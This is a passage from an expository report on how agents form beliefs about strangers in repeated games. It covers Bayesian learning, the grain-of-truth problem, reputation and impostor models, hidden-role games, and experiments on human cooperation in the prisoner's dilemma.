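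The proof adds one hypothesis to an ordinary prior. Under this hypothesis, the world behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule, but the first time it disobeys, it goes to "hell" and gets a reward of 0 forever. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let ε be the tiny reward. Leike and Hutter choose the prior so that, for as long as the agent obeys,

P(hell if it disobeys) = 1/(1 + ε)

P(ordinary world) = ε/(1 + ε)

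Disobeying can then bring at most 1 × ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore obeys as long as obeying is worth more than ε. The two hypotheses make the same predictions about an obedient agent, so no observation ever changes these probabilities.

In the stag hunt, a much weaker fear is enough to stop a hunter from ever trying stag. Suppose he believes that if he tries stag even once, he may go hungry for the rest of his life. He gets 3 a day from hunting hare, and at most 4 a day from trying stag if the fear is unfounded. He will therefore hunt hare forever if he gives the fear a probability above one quarter. Looking further ahead helped the hunters in the table, but it doesn't help him, because the loss he imagines lasts as long as the gain.

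Leike and Hutter contrast this with pure prediction, where changing from one such prior to another adds only a limited number of mistakes. They show that no similar guarantee is possible for an agent that chooses its own actions, but note that extra exploration can reduce the problem. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. A hunter who puts the chance of having met an ally at 1 per cent would act as if he had met one in about one draw out of a hundred. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that players who all use Thompson sampling over a suitably broad set of hypotheses come to play approximate best responses to each other, even if none of them knows the rules at first.

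But the proof measures only how well a player does from its current position, so earlier losses don't count. A player that experiments with defection against Trigger and then defects for the rest of the match, earning 1 a round, counts as playing optimally after the experiment because nothing will bring Trigger's cooperation back. Random exploration corrects unfounded fears, but an agent that explores everything will also make the mistakes that its fears would have prevented.

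### When the true type is missing

So far the modeller has given the truth some probability. The difficulty of ensuring this is known as the grain of truth problem. It arises in the family of prisoner's dilemma strategies above if tit-for-tat is added, because the best response to some beliefs is then no longer in the family. Two players who both use best responses are therefore no longer guaranteed to give each other's actual strategy some probability. As Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein remark, a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it models. Two agents that model each other can't both meet this requirement.

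John Nachbar (1997) proved that choosing a better list of types would not remove the problem. His argument can be illustrated with matching pennies, in which the modeller wins if the two coins match. Suppose the modeller's best plan, s, involves no randomness and is simple enough to belong on a reasonable list of types. The plan s′, which always shows the opposite side from s, is just as simple, so it belongs on the list too. If the modeller learns to predict an opponent who uses s′, it will start to match the opponent's coin. But s never matches s′, so either the modeller fails to learn to predict a type on its own list, or s was not its best plan.

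Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise Nachbar's result as a conflict between four conditions. The first is that players learn to predict each other. The other three concern the list of strategies: it stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions; for every randomised strategy on it, it also contains a fixed one that only makes moves the randomised one might plausibly have made; and it includes a nearly best response for each player.

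The theorem excludes the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always better, and the one-shot stag hunt, where a hunter can guarantee himself 3. It does cover some games in which both players want the same outcome. Suppose two people each get 1 if they open the same box out of two. A modeller that prepares for every possible habit must prepare for a partner who always opens the box it doesn't. If it assumes the partner is an ally trying to match it, it can ignore that habit. This assumption makes the modeller less cautious, but it may be what allows the pair to coordinate.

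Foster and Young (2001), in *Impossibility of predicting*, concluded that in some very simple games where players are unsure of each other's payoffs, rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, or come close to a Nash equilibrium.

The argument also works with matching pennies. Suppose small random amounts change each payoff, so that the modeller gets 1.003 for matching on heads, 0.998 for matching on tails and 0 otherwise. It has a reason to randomise only if it thinks the other player will choose heads with probability exactly 0.998/2.001, or about 0.49875. With any other belief, one side is strictly better and the modeller will choose it. Since the payoffs vary continuously, the chance of an exact tie is zero, so rational players don't randomise. But if neither player randomises and each can predict the other, the one who is losing could start to win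 by changing sides. So at least one of them must fail to predict the other or fail to respond.

In a zero-sum game, a modeller that can't predict its opponent can still play a maximin strategy. Nachbar's and Foster and Young's results are a bigger problem for the claim that Bayesian learning explains why people or programs reach an equilibrium.

### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a way around these results by giving every player access to the same imaginary device, a reflective oracle. A player can ask the oracle whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may also use the oracle, so players can ask about programs that reason about them without simulating each other forever.

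The oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p, which prevents a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and both answers are consistent with what the program does.

The same freedom solves the problem in matching pennies. A player asks the oracle which side is better, and when both are equally good, the oracle's random answer serves as a coin toss. The set of strategies that a program can carry out with the oracle's help includes every ordinary computable strategy, as well as best responses to beliefs about the whole set. Each player's prior can therefore contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the other player's actual strategy.

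Wyeth and colleagues explain how this avoids both earlier results. The set violates Nachbar's third condition because it includes randomised strategies that no fixed strategy in the set can imitate. Foster and Young's argument fails because the set of programs is countable, so nobody can shift the payoffs by an arbitrary real number. It also fails because the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to create exact ties. Wyeth and colleagues also fill a gap in the 2016 proof, which dealt with Thompson sampling in unknown games, by proving that ordinary Bayesian players who know the game converge to approximate equilibrium play, as Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the construction to agents that also predict their own actions.

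A program can approximate some reflective oracles by giving answers that converge on the right ones as it runs, but it cannot determine at any point how close they are. The assumption that all the players use the same oracle is harder to accept. When several answers would be consistent, the oracle picks one, and every player must rely on that pick. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify in general, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Like Harsanyi's shared prior, a shared oracle gives the players some common ground that true strangers lack.

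### Noticing that the list is wrong

A modeller with a short list of types and no oracle may become confident in a wrong type. Suppose it considers two types of hunter, one who hunts stag 90 per cent of the time and one who does so 10 per cent of the time, and thinks them equally likely. The hunter it meets actually chooses by tossing a fair coin, and after 100 days has hunted stag 55 times, which is a normal result for a fair coin. Each stag multiplies the odds in favour of the first type by 9, and each hare divides them by 9. With ten more stags than hares, the odds are 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. The modeller therefore hunts stag and expects to earn 3.6 a day, but it earns 2 on average.

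Bayes' rule compares the types on the list only with each other, so it can't show that all of them fit badly. A simple way to find out is to check each type's predictions against the data. For example, a hunter who goes for stag 90 per cent of the time would almost never do so as few as 55 times in 100. Albrecht and colleagues developed an automatic statistical test of this kind that runs during play, and it was highly accurate in their experiments. They also show that a wrong list does no harm in some tasks, as long as its types resemble the true ones in the ways that matter for completing the task.

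*Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players who rely on such tests. Each player holds a hypothesis about its opponents, frequently tests it against their recent actions and adopts a new one when it fails. They are only almost rational, since they play nearly best replies to their beliefs. A player that can discard its hypotheses does not need to consider the true one from the start, but it still needs evidence to test them against, and a hunter who never tries stag in the hidden game has no such evidence.

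### Measuring how much priors matter

The 2015 experiments can't show how much priors matter with strangers in general, because the partner's true type was always on HBA's list and HBA saw every move. A fuller test would give two copies of a modeller different priors, one hopeful and one suspicious, and pair both with the same partners. Some partners would have types missing from the list, and in some games the modeller would see its partner's choice only by taking a risk.

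Researchers could then compare the two copies' beliefs as well as their payoffs late in the match. If the beliefs still differed, at least one copy would have failed to gather or use the evidence, and more exploration might help. If the beliefs agreed but the payoffs differed, the early moves would have changed the partner permanently, and later learning would not make up the loss. If both agreed, the prior would have lowered the modeller's payoffs only while it was learning.

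How much lasting damage a suspicious opening does would still depend on the partners. It does little with partners who play like tit-for-tat, which cooperates again as soon as the modeller does, but a great deal with partners who play like Trigger, which never cooperates again after a defection. Data on how often real people and programs return to cooperation after a partner's early defection would therefore be more useful for judging how much priors matter than further proofs about what happens in the limit.

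## Whether an adversary can profit by posing as an ally

The co-players in the last section reacted to what the modeller did, but a more calculating stranger also reacts to what the modeller believes. If it knows the modeller thinks it might be an ally, it can behave like one for as long as that benefits it and then stop. In the early 1980s, economists worked out when this strategy benefits the adversary, while trying to explain why people cooperate in games where selfish players should defect from the start.

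### A small chance of tit-for-tat

Two selfish players who know they will play exactly ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma will defect in every round, by the same backward reasoning that kept two selfish players from ever starting the ten trust games. Each gets 10 in total, but would have got 30 if both had cooperated throughout.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that this reasoning fails if the modeller gives even a small probability to the stranger being able to play only tit-for-tat. A selfish stranger then has a reputation to protect. If it defects when tit-for-tat would have cooperated, the modeller knows it is selfish, and both defect for the rest of the match.

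We can illustrate the reasoning by working backwards through a three-round game in which the modeller thinks the stranger is equally likely to be a Trigger player or a selfish one. The calculation is shorter with Trigger than with tit-for-tat because Trigger never forgives.

1. In round 3, the modeller and a selfish stranger both defect. A Trigger player cooperates if the modeller has cooperated so far.
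2. In round 2, a selfish stranger defects, because the modeller will defect in round 3 anyway. The modeller cooperates. Over the last two rounds this earns it 3 + 5 from Trigger or 0 + 1 from a selfish stranger, an average of 4.5. Defecting would earn it 5 + 1 or 1 + 1, an average of 4.
3. In round 1, a selfish stranger cooperates. It gets 3, then 5 by betraying the modeller, then 1, or 9 in all. Defecting at once would bring 5 + 1 + 1, or 7. The modeller cooperates too, because 3 + 4.5 is more than the 7 it would get by defecting.

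In a longer match with the same prior, the betrayal still comes in the second-to-last round.

| Stranger | Three rounds: stranger's total | Three rounds: modeller's total | Ten rounds: stranger's total | Ten rounds: modeller's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, and the modeller knows it | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Selfish, posing as Trigger | 9 | 4 | 30 | 25 |
| Trigger | 6 | 11 | 27 | 32 |

The modeller believes the impostor is a Trigger player, so the two cooperate for eight rounds before the impostor defects in the ninth. The modeller still gets 25, whereas it would get 10 if it had correctly identified the impostor. The modeller also plans to defect in the last round against a real Trigger player.

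Tit-for-tat makes the last rounds harder to analyse because it cooperates again once the other player does. In the three-round game, the modeller could defect in round 1, cooperate in round 2 and defect again in round 3, for an average of 8 instead of 7.5. Kreps and colleagues therefore prove that the number of rounds with any defection has a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the match, but they don't describe the last rounds exactly.

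Their proof compares the one-time gain from defecting openly with the gain from staying hidden, which grows over the rounds. A selfish stranger that exposes itself gets at most 4 points more than mutual defection would give it, and only in one round. The value of staying hidden depends on how much the modeller can expect from cooperating. The modeller can always play Trigger, which earns 2 points a round more than mutual defection if the stranger really plays tit-for-tat and loses at most 1 point in total if it doesn't. A selfish stranger that copies tit-for-tat finishes within 5 points of the modeller, so it shares in those gains.

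With the payoffs used here, a selfish stranger must play exactly like tit-for-tat while more than 2 + 6/q rounds remain, where q is the probability the modeller gives to the stranger being a tit-for-tat player. This threshold is 62 rounds if q is 0.1 and 602 if q is 0.01. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are loose, so cooperation may last much longer.

An adversary can profit by posing as an ally even if the modeller isn't fooled. Suppose the modeller knows that the stranger is selfish, but the stranger isn't sure that it knows. The stranger plays tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive the modeller, and the modeller pretends to be deceived because it also gains from the cooperation. The argument for constant defection requires the stranger's selfishness to be common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

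### Which ally the modeller has in mind

Tit-for-tat and Trigger give a selfish modeller a reason to cooperate because they punish defection. If the modeller instead believed that its ally would cooperate unconditionally, it would defect, so a stranger would gain nothing by posing as such an ally.

Kreps and colleagues also consider a stranger who might prefer mutual cooperation to successful betrayal, as a player in a stag hunt does. If only the stranger's preferences are in doubt, the two never cooperate. Both know that the selfish modeller will defect in the last round, so even a friendly stranger defects then, and cooperation unravels as before. If each player thinks the other might be friendly, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but they can also defect throughout. In this game, a belief about how the stranger will act does more to sustain cooperation than a belief about what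 it wants.

### Posing as an adversary

A stranger can also gain by seeming hostile. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) studies a chain store with branches in many towns. A local rival in each town decides in turn whether to open a shop. If the rival stays out, it gets 0 and the chain gets more than 1. If the rival enters and the chain accepts it, the rival gets 0.5 and the chain gets 0. If the chain instead starts a price war, the rival loses 0.5 and the chain loses 1.

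A price war in the last town would be pointless, since no later rival could learn from it. Reinhard Selten had used this to argue that the chain would never fight and every rival would enter. Kreps and Wilson suppose instead that the rivals believe there is a 1 in 10 chance that the chain enjoys price wars.

| Towns left | Rival's probability that the chain is tough | Chance that entry would start a price war | What the rival does |
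|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 0.10 | 0.8 or more | Stays out |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.4 | Enters |
| 2, after one price war | 0.25 | 0.5 | Either |
| 1, after two price wars | 0.50 | 0.5 | Either |

A weak chain fights in the early towns because giving way once would reveal its weakness to every remaining rival. Near the end it fights only sometimes, and each price war makes the next rival more afraid.

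Few towns are at risk even when the rivals are nearly certain that the chain is weak. A rival enters only if it sees at least an even chance that the chain will give way, so if the chain fights, the probability that it is tough at least doubles. As with the surprises counted in the last section, a probability that starts at 1 in 1,000 can double only nine times without exceeding 1, so only about the last ten rivals ever consider entering. In a chain of 100 towns, at least the first 90 rivals stay out.

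A cautious modeller therefore has some influence over how hostile strangers appear, because giving way to anyone who might be an adversary rewards ordinary agents for acting like adversaries. Refusing to give way has drawbacks too. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, the chain faces a single rival who might also be tough. Each side keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give up, and two weak players can both lose money for a long time.

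### Friends and enemies

The impostors so far were selfish, and harmed the modeller only when it suited them. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) asks when an agent should trust another whose motives are uncertain, such as an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy. A friend wants the listener to do well, and an enemy wants the opposite. The listener can judge the adviser only by its record, so an enemy has a reason to give accurate and valuable information until it can profit by exploiting the trust it has earned. Sobel uses the theory to explain when an agent will exploit that trust, and why long relationships can work without binding contracts.

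A two-round example, simpler than Sobel's models, shows how the enemy's choice depends on the stakes. An adviser gives a client one investment tip per round. If the client follows the tip, it gains the stake when the tip is good and loses it when the tip is bad. If the client ignores the tip, it gets 0. Either way, it learns afterwards whether the tip was good. A friend always gives good tips. An enemy gains whatever the client loses, and vice versa.

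In the last round an enemy always gives a bad tip, so the client should follow the tip only if the adviser is more likely to be a friend than an enemy. Suppose the client's probability for a friend is 0.6 and the stakes are 10 and then 30. An enemy that cheats at once gains 10, and the client never believes it again. An enemy that is honest first loses 10 and then gains 30, for a profit of 20. It therefore tells the truth in the first round. With stakes s₁ and s₂ and a client who will follow both tips, waiting pays when

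s₂ − s₁ > s₁

that is, when the second stake is more than twice the first. The good first tip tells the client nothing, because a friend and an enemy would both have given it.

Suppose the client's probability that it is dealing with a friend is only 0.4. It would ignore a single tip, but with two rounds it should follow the first. An enemy can't always be honest in the first round, because the client's probability would then stay at 0.4 and it would ignore the second tip. In equilibrium, an enemy is honest in the first round with probability 2/3. The first tip is therefore good with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8, and the client expects to gain 6 by following it. A good tip raises the probability of a friend to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, which is just enough for the client to be willing to follow the second.

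| Client's probability for a friend | Stakes of 10, then 30 | Stakes of 10, then 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | The client follows both tips. An enemy is honest and then cheats. | The client follows the first tip. An enemy cheats at once. |
| 0.4 | The client follows the first tip and, if it was good, follows the second two times in three. An enemy is honest at first two times in three. | The client follows the first tip half the time and, if it was good, follows the second. An enemy is honest at first one time in six. |
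| 0.2 | The client follows neither tip. | The client follows neither tip. |

A client with a prior of 0.4 that the adviser is an ally trusts the first tip more when a larger stake is still to come, because an enemy then has more reason to give an honest tip. To follow a single tip, the client needs a probability of at least 1/2 that the adviser is an ally, and to follow the first of two, at least 1/4. The threshold halves with each extra round, as it does in the chain-store game.

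The enemy's profit in this game always comes from the client. With a prior of 0.6 and rising stakes, a client loses 20 if it meets an enemy but gains 16 on average, because most advisers are friends.

An agent with different but not opposed interests can leave the modeller better off by posing as an ally. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) describes a board that fills a post for five terms. One candidate is reliably worth 0.5 a term. A second, abler candidate is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he follows his own. The board thinks there is a 1 in 3 chance that he shares its preference. For a single term it would choose the safe candidate, but with five terms to fill, it appoints the abler one for the first four. If he disagrees with the board, he follows its policy for three terms to keep the job, and in the fourth he follows it with probability one half.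 The board then gets about 3.9 on average over the five terms, compared with 2.5 if it had known his views from the start.

So an impostor can profit without the modeller losing. In the prisoner's dilemma and the board's appointment, a stranger posing as an ally has to create something that benefits both itself and the modeller. In the tipping game, the stranger only gives the client money temporarily, intending to take back more.

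### What people do when a partner might be cooperative

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller, 1993) tested the reputation theory by changing what people believed about their partners. Each participant made 200 choices in one of four conditions.

| Condition | Games | Chance that the partner is a tit-for-tat program | Overall cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
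| Computer50 | 20 games of ten rounds | 50% | Highest |
| Partners | 20 games of ten rounds | None | Middle |
| Computer0 | 20 games of ten rounds | 0.1% | Middle |
| Strangers | 200 games of one round | None | Lowest |

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) summarise the results in their *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. By the end of the session, more than 60% of people in each of the ten-round conditions cooperated in the first round. Cooperation stayed above 50% for at least six rounds and fell below 10% in the last round. In the Strangers condition, cooperation was below 30% over the last ten games. Cooperation did not differ significantly between the Partners and Computer0 conditions, but both differed significantly from the other two.

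A higher chance of meeting the program therefore made people more cooperative. But people in the Partners condition also cooperated until near the end, even though they had no reason to expect a program. They apparently already believed that some people are conditional cooperators, and this belief had some basis. Andreoni and Miller found that some cooperation lasted through all 200 games in the Strangers condition, where participants had no reputation to protect. The researchers conclude that people's reputations for cooperating were well deserved.

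If selfish players learn from experience, betrayals should come earlier and earlier as each tries to defect just before the other. The early evidence conflicted. When Selten and Rolf Stoecker had people play 25 ten-round games in 1986, the average round in which players meant to defect fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th. In two of Andreoni and Miller's conditions, the first defection came later as play went on, moving from before round 2 to after round 5.

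To explain the difference, *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalysed data on 340 people from five experiments and added a new experiment. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, people learn to cooperate conditionally up to a certain round and then defect, which removes many early defections, so cooperation seems to improve. Once they play this way, that round slowly becomes earlier in every version of the game. In simulations based on the data, some cooperation survived long experience when the payoffs favoured it.

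About 40% of the players in one online experiment kept cooperating until their partner defected, even when this considerably reduced their payoffs. The experiment, run by Mao and colleagues and described by Embrey and colleagues, had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. When Cox and colleagues showed players how their partners had behaved in an earlier game, the players cooperated more. They should have cooperated less if cooperation depended on selfish people hiding their type.

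In *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Chakraborty (2023) separates players' motives by making the payoffs shrink from round to round. Selfish players should then cooperate less at the start, since they have less future to protect, and should always defect at the end. When payoffs shrank faster, people did cooperate less at the start, but they cooperated more at the end, when they gave up almost nothing by doing so. Chakraborty estimates that 40–49% of participants were selfish, 36–45% got extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation and 6–20% cared about their partner's payoff. A modeller that gives conditional cooperators a substantial prior is therefore about right for a population like this one. But someone who cooperates when little is at stake may still defect when the stakes are high, even without having planned to.

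People's beliefs about their partners are least reliable when betrayal is most likely. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024) asked players to predict their partners' moves and found the predictions generally accurate. An earlier version of the study (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2021) described small errors, including too much optimism late in games with a known end.

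People also calculate less well than the theory assumes. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told participants that they were playing a program that used the strategy this report calls Trigger, so nobody had to guess the partner's type. Only 1–3% of them played exactly as a rational player would. The reputation models predict the overall pattern of cooperation followed by a late collapse better than they predict individual behaviour.

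### Traitors in hidden-role games

In hidden-role games, posing as an ally is part of the rules. In the five-player version of *The Resistance: Avalon*, a card secretly assigns each player to the loyal side or the spies, and the two spies know each other. Players propose and vote on small teams to send on missions, and a spy on a team can secretly sabotage its mission. The loyal side needs three successful missions. One loyal player, Merlin, knows who the spies are. Merlin must hide this because the spies can still win at the end by identifying Merlin.

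A spy on the first mission faces the same choice as the enemy adviser. The spy can sabotage the mission, which scores a point now but raises suspicion later, or hold back, which gives the other side a point but earns the spy some trust. Suppose Ann and Ben go on the first mission and it succeeds. Cara, who is loyal, initially believed there was a one-half probability that Ann was a spy.

| What each spy does on a first mission | Cara's probability that Ann is a spy after a success |
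|---|---|
| Always sabotages it | 0 |
| Sabotages it half the time | 0.38 |
| Never sabotages it | 0.5 |

The success is evidence of Ann's innocence only to the extent that a spy would have been likely to cause a failure. To interpret it, Cara needs a belief about how patient the spies are, and the spies take that belief into account when they decide how patient to be.

Even the five-player game has at least 10⁵⁶ information sets, which are situations as they appear to one player. DeepRole, the program in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (2019), handled this by ruling out any assignment of roles that contradicted what had happened and using a standard method for approximating equilibrium play. It used neural networks to estimate each side's chance of winning from positions it couldn't search to the end. DeepRole outperformed both human players and other programs of the time,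 but the paper left conversation, where people do much of their lying and lie detection, to future work.

*Hidden-Role Games* (2023) later solved several versions with up to six players exactly, after simplifications that shrank the largest one to 2.2 million information sets. An exact solution shows how well loyal players can do even against spies who coordinate perfectly. The solution relies on everyone knowing how many spies there are, so the players start with a correct shared prior, which a modeller meeting a stranger doesn't have.

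### Limiting what a false friend can take

A modeller that can't identify an enemy may still be able to control how much it risks at each stage. In the tipping example, suppose the client can divide a stake of 40 between the two rounds and thinks the adviser is a friend with probability 0.6. The table assumes that an enemy cheats at whichever time suits it best.

| First stake | Second stake | Client's total with a friend | Client's total with an enemy | Average |
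|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 40 | −30 | 12 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | −20 | 16 |
| 13.3 | 26.7 | 40 | −13.3 | 18.7 |
| 10 | 30 | 40 | −20 | 16 |
| 5 | 35 | 40 | −30 | 12 |

In the best plan, the second stake is exactly twice the first. A larger first stake gives an enemy more to take immediately, and a smaller one lets it gain the client's trust by giving up too little.

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, reach a similar answer for a prisoner's dilemma played twice, in which some players like to cooperate with cooperative partners. Payoffs are highest when the second game's stakes are one and a half to two times the first's, and their experiment confirmed that starting small is best. They warn, however, that small early stakes make it more attractive to cooperate at first to exploit the other player later. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small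 to communicate*, study repeated advice where the uncertainty is about the listener's interests. They too find that stakes rise over time when the conflict of interest could be large.

With more rounds, the client can keep doubling the stakes. Suppose they are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the client stops after the first bad tip. If an enemy cheats in the fourth round, the client has gained 7 and loses 8, so it ends 1 down. The result is the same if the enemy cheats in any other round. A friend would bring the client 31, so following the tips is worthwhile if the chance of a friend is above 1 in 32. If the stakes tripled instead, an enemy could wait for the fifth round and take 81 from a client that had gained only 40. Ganzfried and Sandholm's poker players follow much the same principle when they risk only what their opponents have already given away.

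This protection works only if an enemy has to benefit the client to gain its trust. If a good tip earned the client only a tenth of what a bad one lost, the stakes could grow by only 10 per cent a round without raising the maximum loss. The client must also find out whether each tip was good before risking more. Some decisions, such as whether to hand over a password, can't be split into smaller ones.

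A modeller might instead hide when the relationship will end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that selfish players can cooperate if the number of rounds is even very slightly short of common knowledge, because they no longer share a definite last round from which to reason backwards. The same uncertainty makes an enemy betray sooner. With stakes of 10 and then 30, an enemy will wait only if the chance of a second round is above two thirds. If the client ends the relationship after one round 40 per cent of the time, an enemy cheats at once and gains 10 instead of 20. But the client also loses many good tips from friends, so with a prior of 0.6 its average gain falls from 16 to 12.8.

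## Whether agents that infer each other's type learn to cooperate

An agent that works out what the other player wants can use that knowledge to cooperate with that player or to exploit them. Qi and Vul (2020), in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, ran tournaments in which the payoffs changed every round. Their agents gave the other player's payoff a fixed weight, which was positive for altruists, zero for selfish agents and negative for spiteful ones. Some agents also used Bayes' rule to infer the other player's weight. When all eight payoffs in a two-by-two game could vary, tit-for-tat did no better than choosing at random. The agent that took over the population was selfish but inferred other agents' weights.

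Other agents that infer types do cooperate. Some do so because their designers made them value the payoffs of agents like themselves. Others are self-interested, but cooperate because they learned alongside agents that were trying to influence them.

### The Bayesian Reciprocator

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, describe an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It cares about another player to the extent that it believes the other cares about people in the same way:

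Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ over j ≠ i of Rⱼ × Bᵢⱼ(U = Uᵢ)

Here Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the payoffs of agents i and j, and Bᵢⱼ(U = Uᵢ) is the probability i assigns to j having the same utility function as i. Agent i values j's payoff as much as its own if it is certain that j is a Reciprocator, and ignores j's payoff if it is certain that j is not.

In the paper's example, a donor can pay 1 to give a receiver 3, or can keep its money. Giving is worth 3B − 1 to a Reciprocator, so it gives if it thinks the chance that the receiver is also a Reciprocator is above one third. After seeing j take action aⱼ in game G, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

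new Bᵢⱼ(U) ∝ P(aⱼ | U, G, Bⱼᵢ) × old Bᵢⱼ(U)

The likelihood depends on Bⱼᵢ, what j believes about i, because a Reciprocator refuses to give to an agent it thinks is selfish.

Each agent assigns a prior probability of 0.5 to another player being its own type and divides the rest equally among the other types. Suppose the other types are a selfish player, who values only its own payoff, and an altruist, who values everyone's payoff equally. Suppose also that players do the opposite of what they intend 5 per cent of the time. Bob is a Reciprocator who has just met Alice.

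| What has happened | Bob's probability that Alice is a Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruist | Value to Bob of giving to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Alice keeps | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.05 | −0.73 |
| Bob keeps, then Alice keeps | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Bob keeps, then Alice gives | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.86 | −0.73 |

If Alice refuses to give on the first turn, Bob concludes that she is probably selfish. If she refuses after Bob has refused, he becomes more confident that she is a Reciprocator, because a Reciprocator would have thought him selfish and retaliated. If she gives despite his refusal, he infers that she is an altruist and stops giving to her. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent a parochial cooperator because it values only the welfare of those it recognises as its own type.

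To interpret Alice's refusal, Bob needs to know her beliefs about him, which depend on his beliefs about her. The Reciprocator avoids this regress by assuming that both players know what they have both seen. Bob assumes Alice believes what an outsider would conclude from the same events. If Bob refused by accident, he knows this but an outsider wouldn't, so he expects Alice to hold the refusal against him.

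### How Reciprocators fare in evolving populations

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a population of ten players made up of Reciprocators, selfish players and altruists. At each step, one player copied another's type, usually that of a successful player, or very occasionally switched to a random type. The games varied between rounds. In each game, a donor chose among gifts with different costs and benefits or gave nothing. Reciprocators were the most common type except under the following conditions.

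| Setting | When selfish players did better |
|---|---|
| Pairs play in private, with 2.5% accidental actions | Fewer than three rounds per pair |
| Pairs play nine rounds in private | Accidental actions reach about 30% |
| Pairs meet once, and everyone watches | Players misperceive 7.5% or more of the actions |

In a longer match, giving can be worthwhile even when fewer partners are Reciprocators. In the give-or-keep game, a Reciprocator that moves first loses 1 to a selfish partner before it stops giving. With another Reciprocator, it gains 2 each time both have had a turn as donor. If the pair has one turn each, giving is worthwhile only if more than a third of partners are Reciprocators, but if they have ten turns each, one in 20 is enough.

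Errors of perception are more damaging than accidents because the players no longer agree about what happened. If Bob gives but Alice thinks he refused, she retaliates by refusing, which looks unprovoked to Bob.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator competed with fixed strategies that included tit-for-tat, constant defection and extortion. It became the most common type for nearly all combinations of match length, error rate and benefit tested, although constant defection still won when matches were very short or errors very frequent. The cooperative fixed strategies failed when more than 10 per cent of actions were accidental, while the Reciprocator tolerated two to three times as many. It forgives more readily when it is more confident that its partner is also a Reciprocator. If Bob thinks there is a 98 per cent chance that Alice is a Reciprocator and a 2 per cent chance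 that she is selfish, one unexpected refusal to give lowers his estimate that she is a Reciprocator only to 72 per cent, and he keeps giving.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues chose a prior of 0.5 to encourage cooperation at the start, and report that other values gave similar results. The variety of games probably helps, because gifts that take little from the giver let suspicious Reciprocators reveal themselves to each other. If Alice and Bob played only give-or-keep, with a prior of 0.1 for their own type, neither would ever give. Each refusal would fit a Reciprocator as well as a selfish player, so the probability of a Reciprocator could never rise above 0.18. But a gift that takes 1 from the giver and brings the receiver 20 is worthwhile whenever that probability is above 0.05, and more than a third of the possible gifts in the simulations take nothing from the giver.

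The simulations favour the Reciprocator in two ways. Its prior covers exactly the types in the tournament, so it always gives some probability to another player's true type. Its selfish rivals consider only the current game and never pose as allies. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake a Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it. This is true while the pretence lasts, but a selfish player that planned ahead, like the impostors in the last section, could give until its final turn and then keep.

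### Bayesian tit-for-tat

*Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) describes another kind of agent, which infers its co-player's strategy instead of its values. The agent starts with a uniform prior over strategies that react to the other player's last move. After each round it updates its beliefs, then plays the strategy it thinks its co-player is most likely to be using. If the co-player seems to cooperate 80 per cent of the time after cooperation and 10 per cent after defection, the agent does the same.

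The players share a resource that can be rich or poor. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1, and raises the partner's by 10 when the resource is rich and by 2 when it is poor. Any defection in the rich state makes the resource poor. Under the strictest rule, only mutual cooperation restores it, and Bayesian tit-for-tat resisted every strategy that returned cooperation at most 40 per cent of the time in the rich state.

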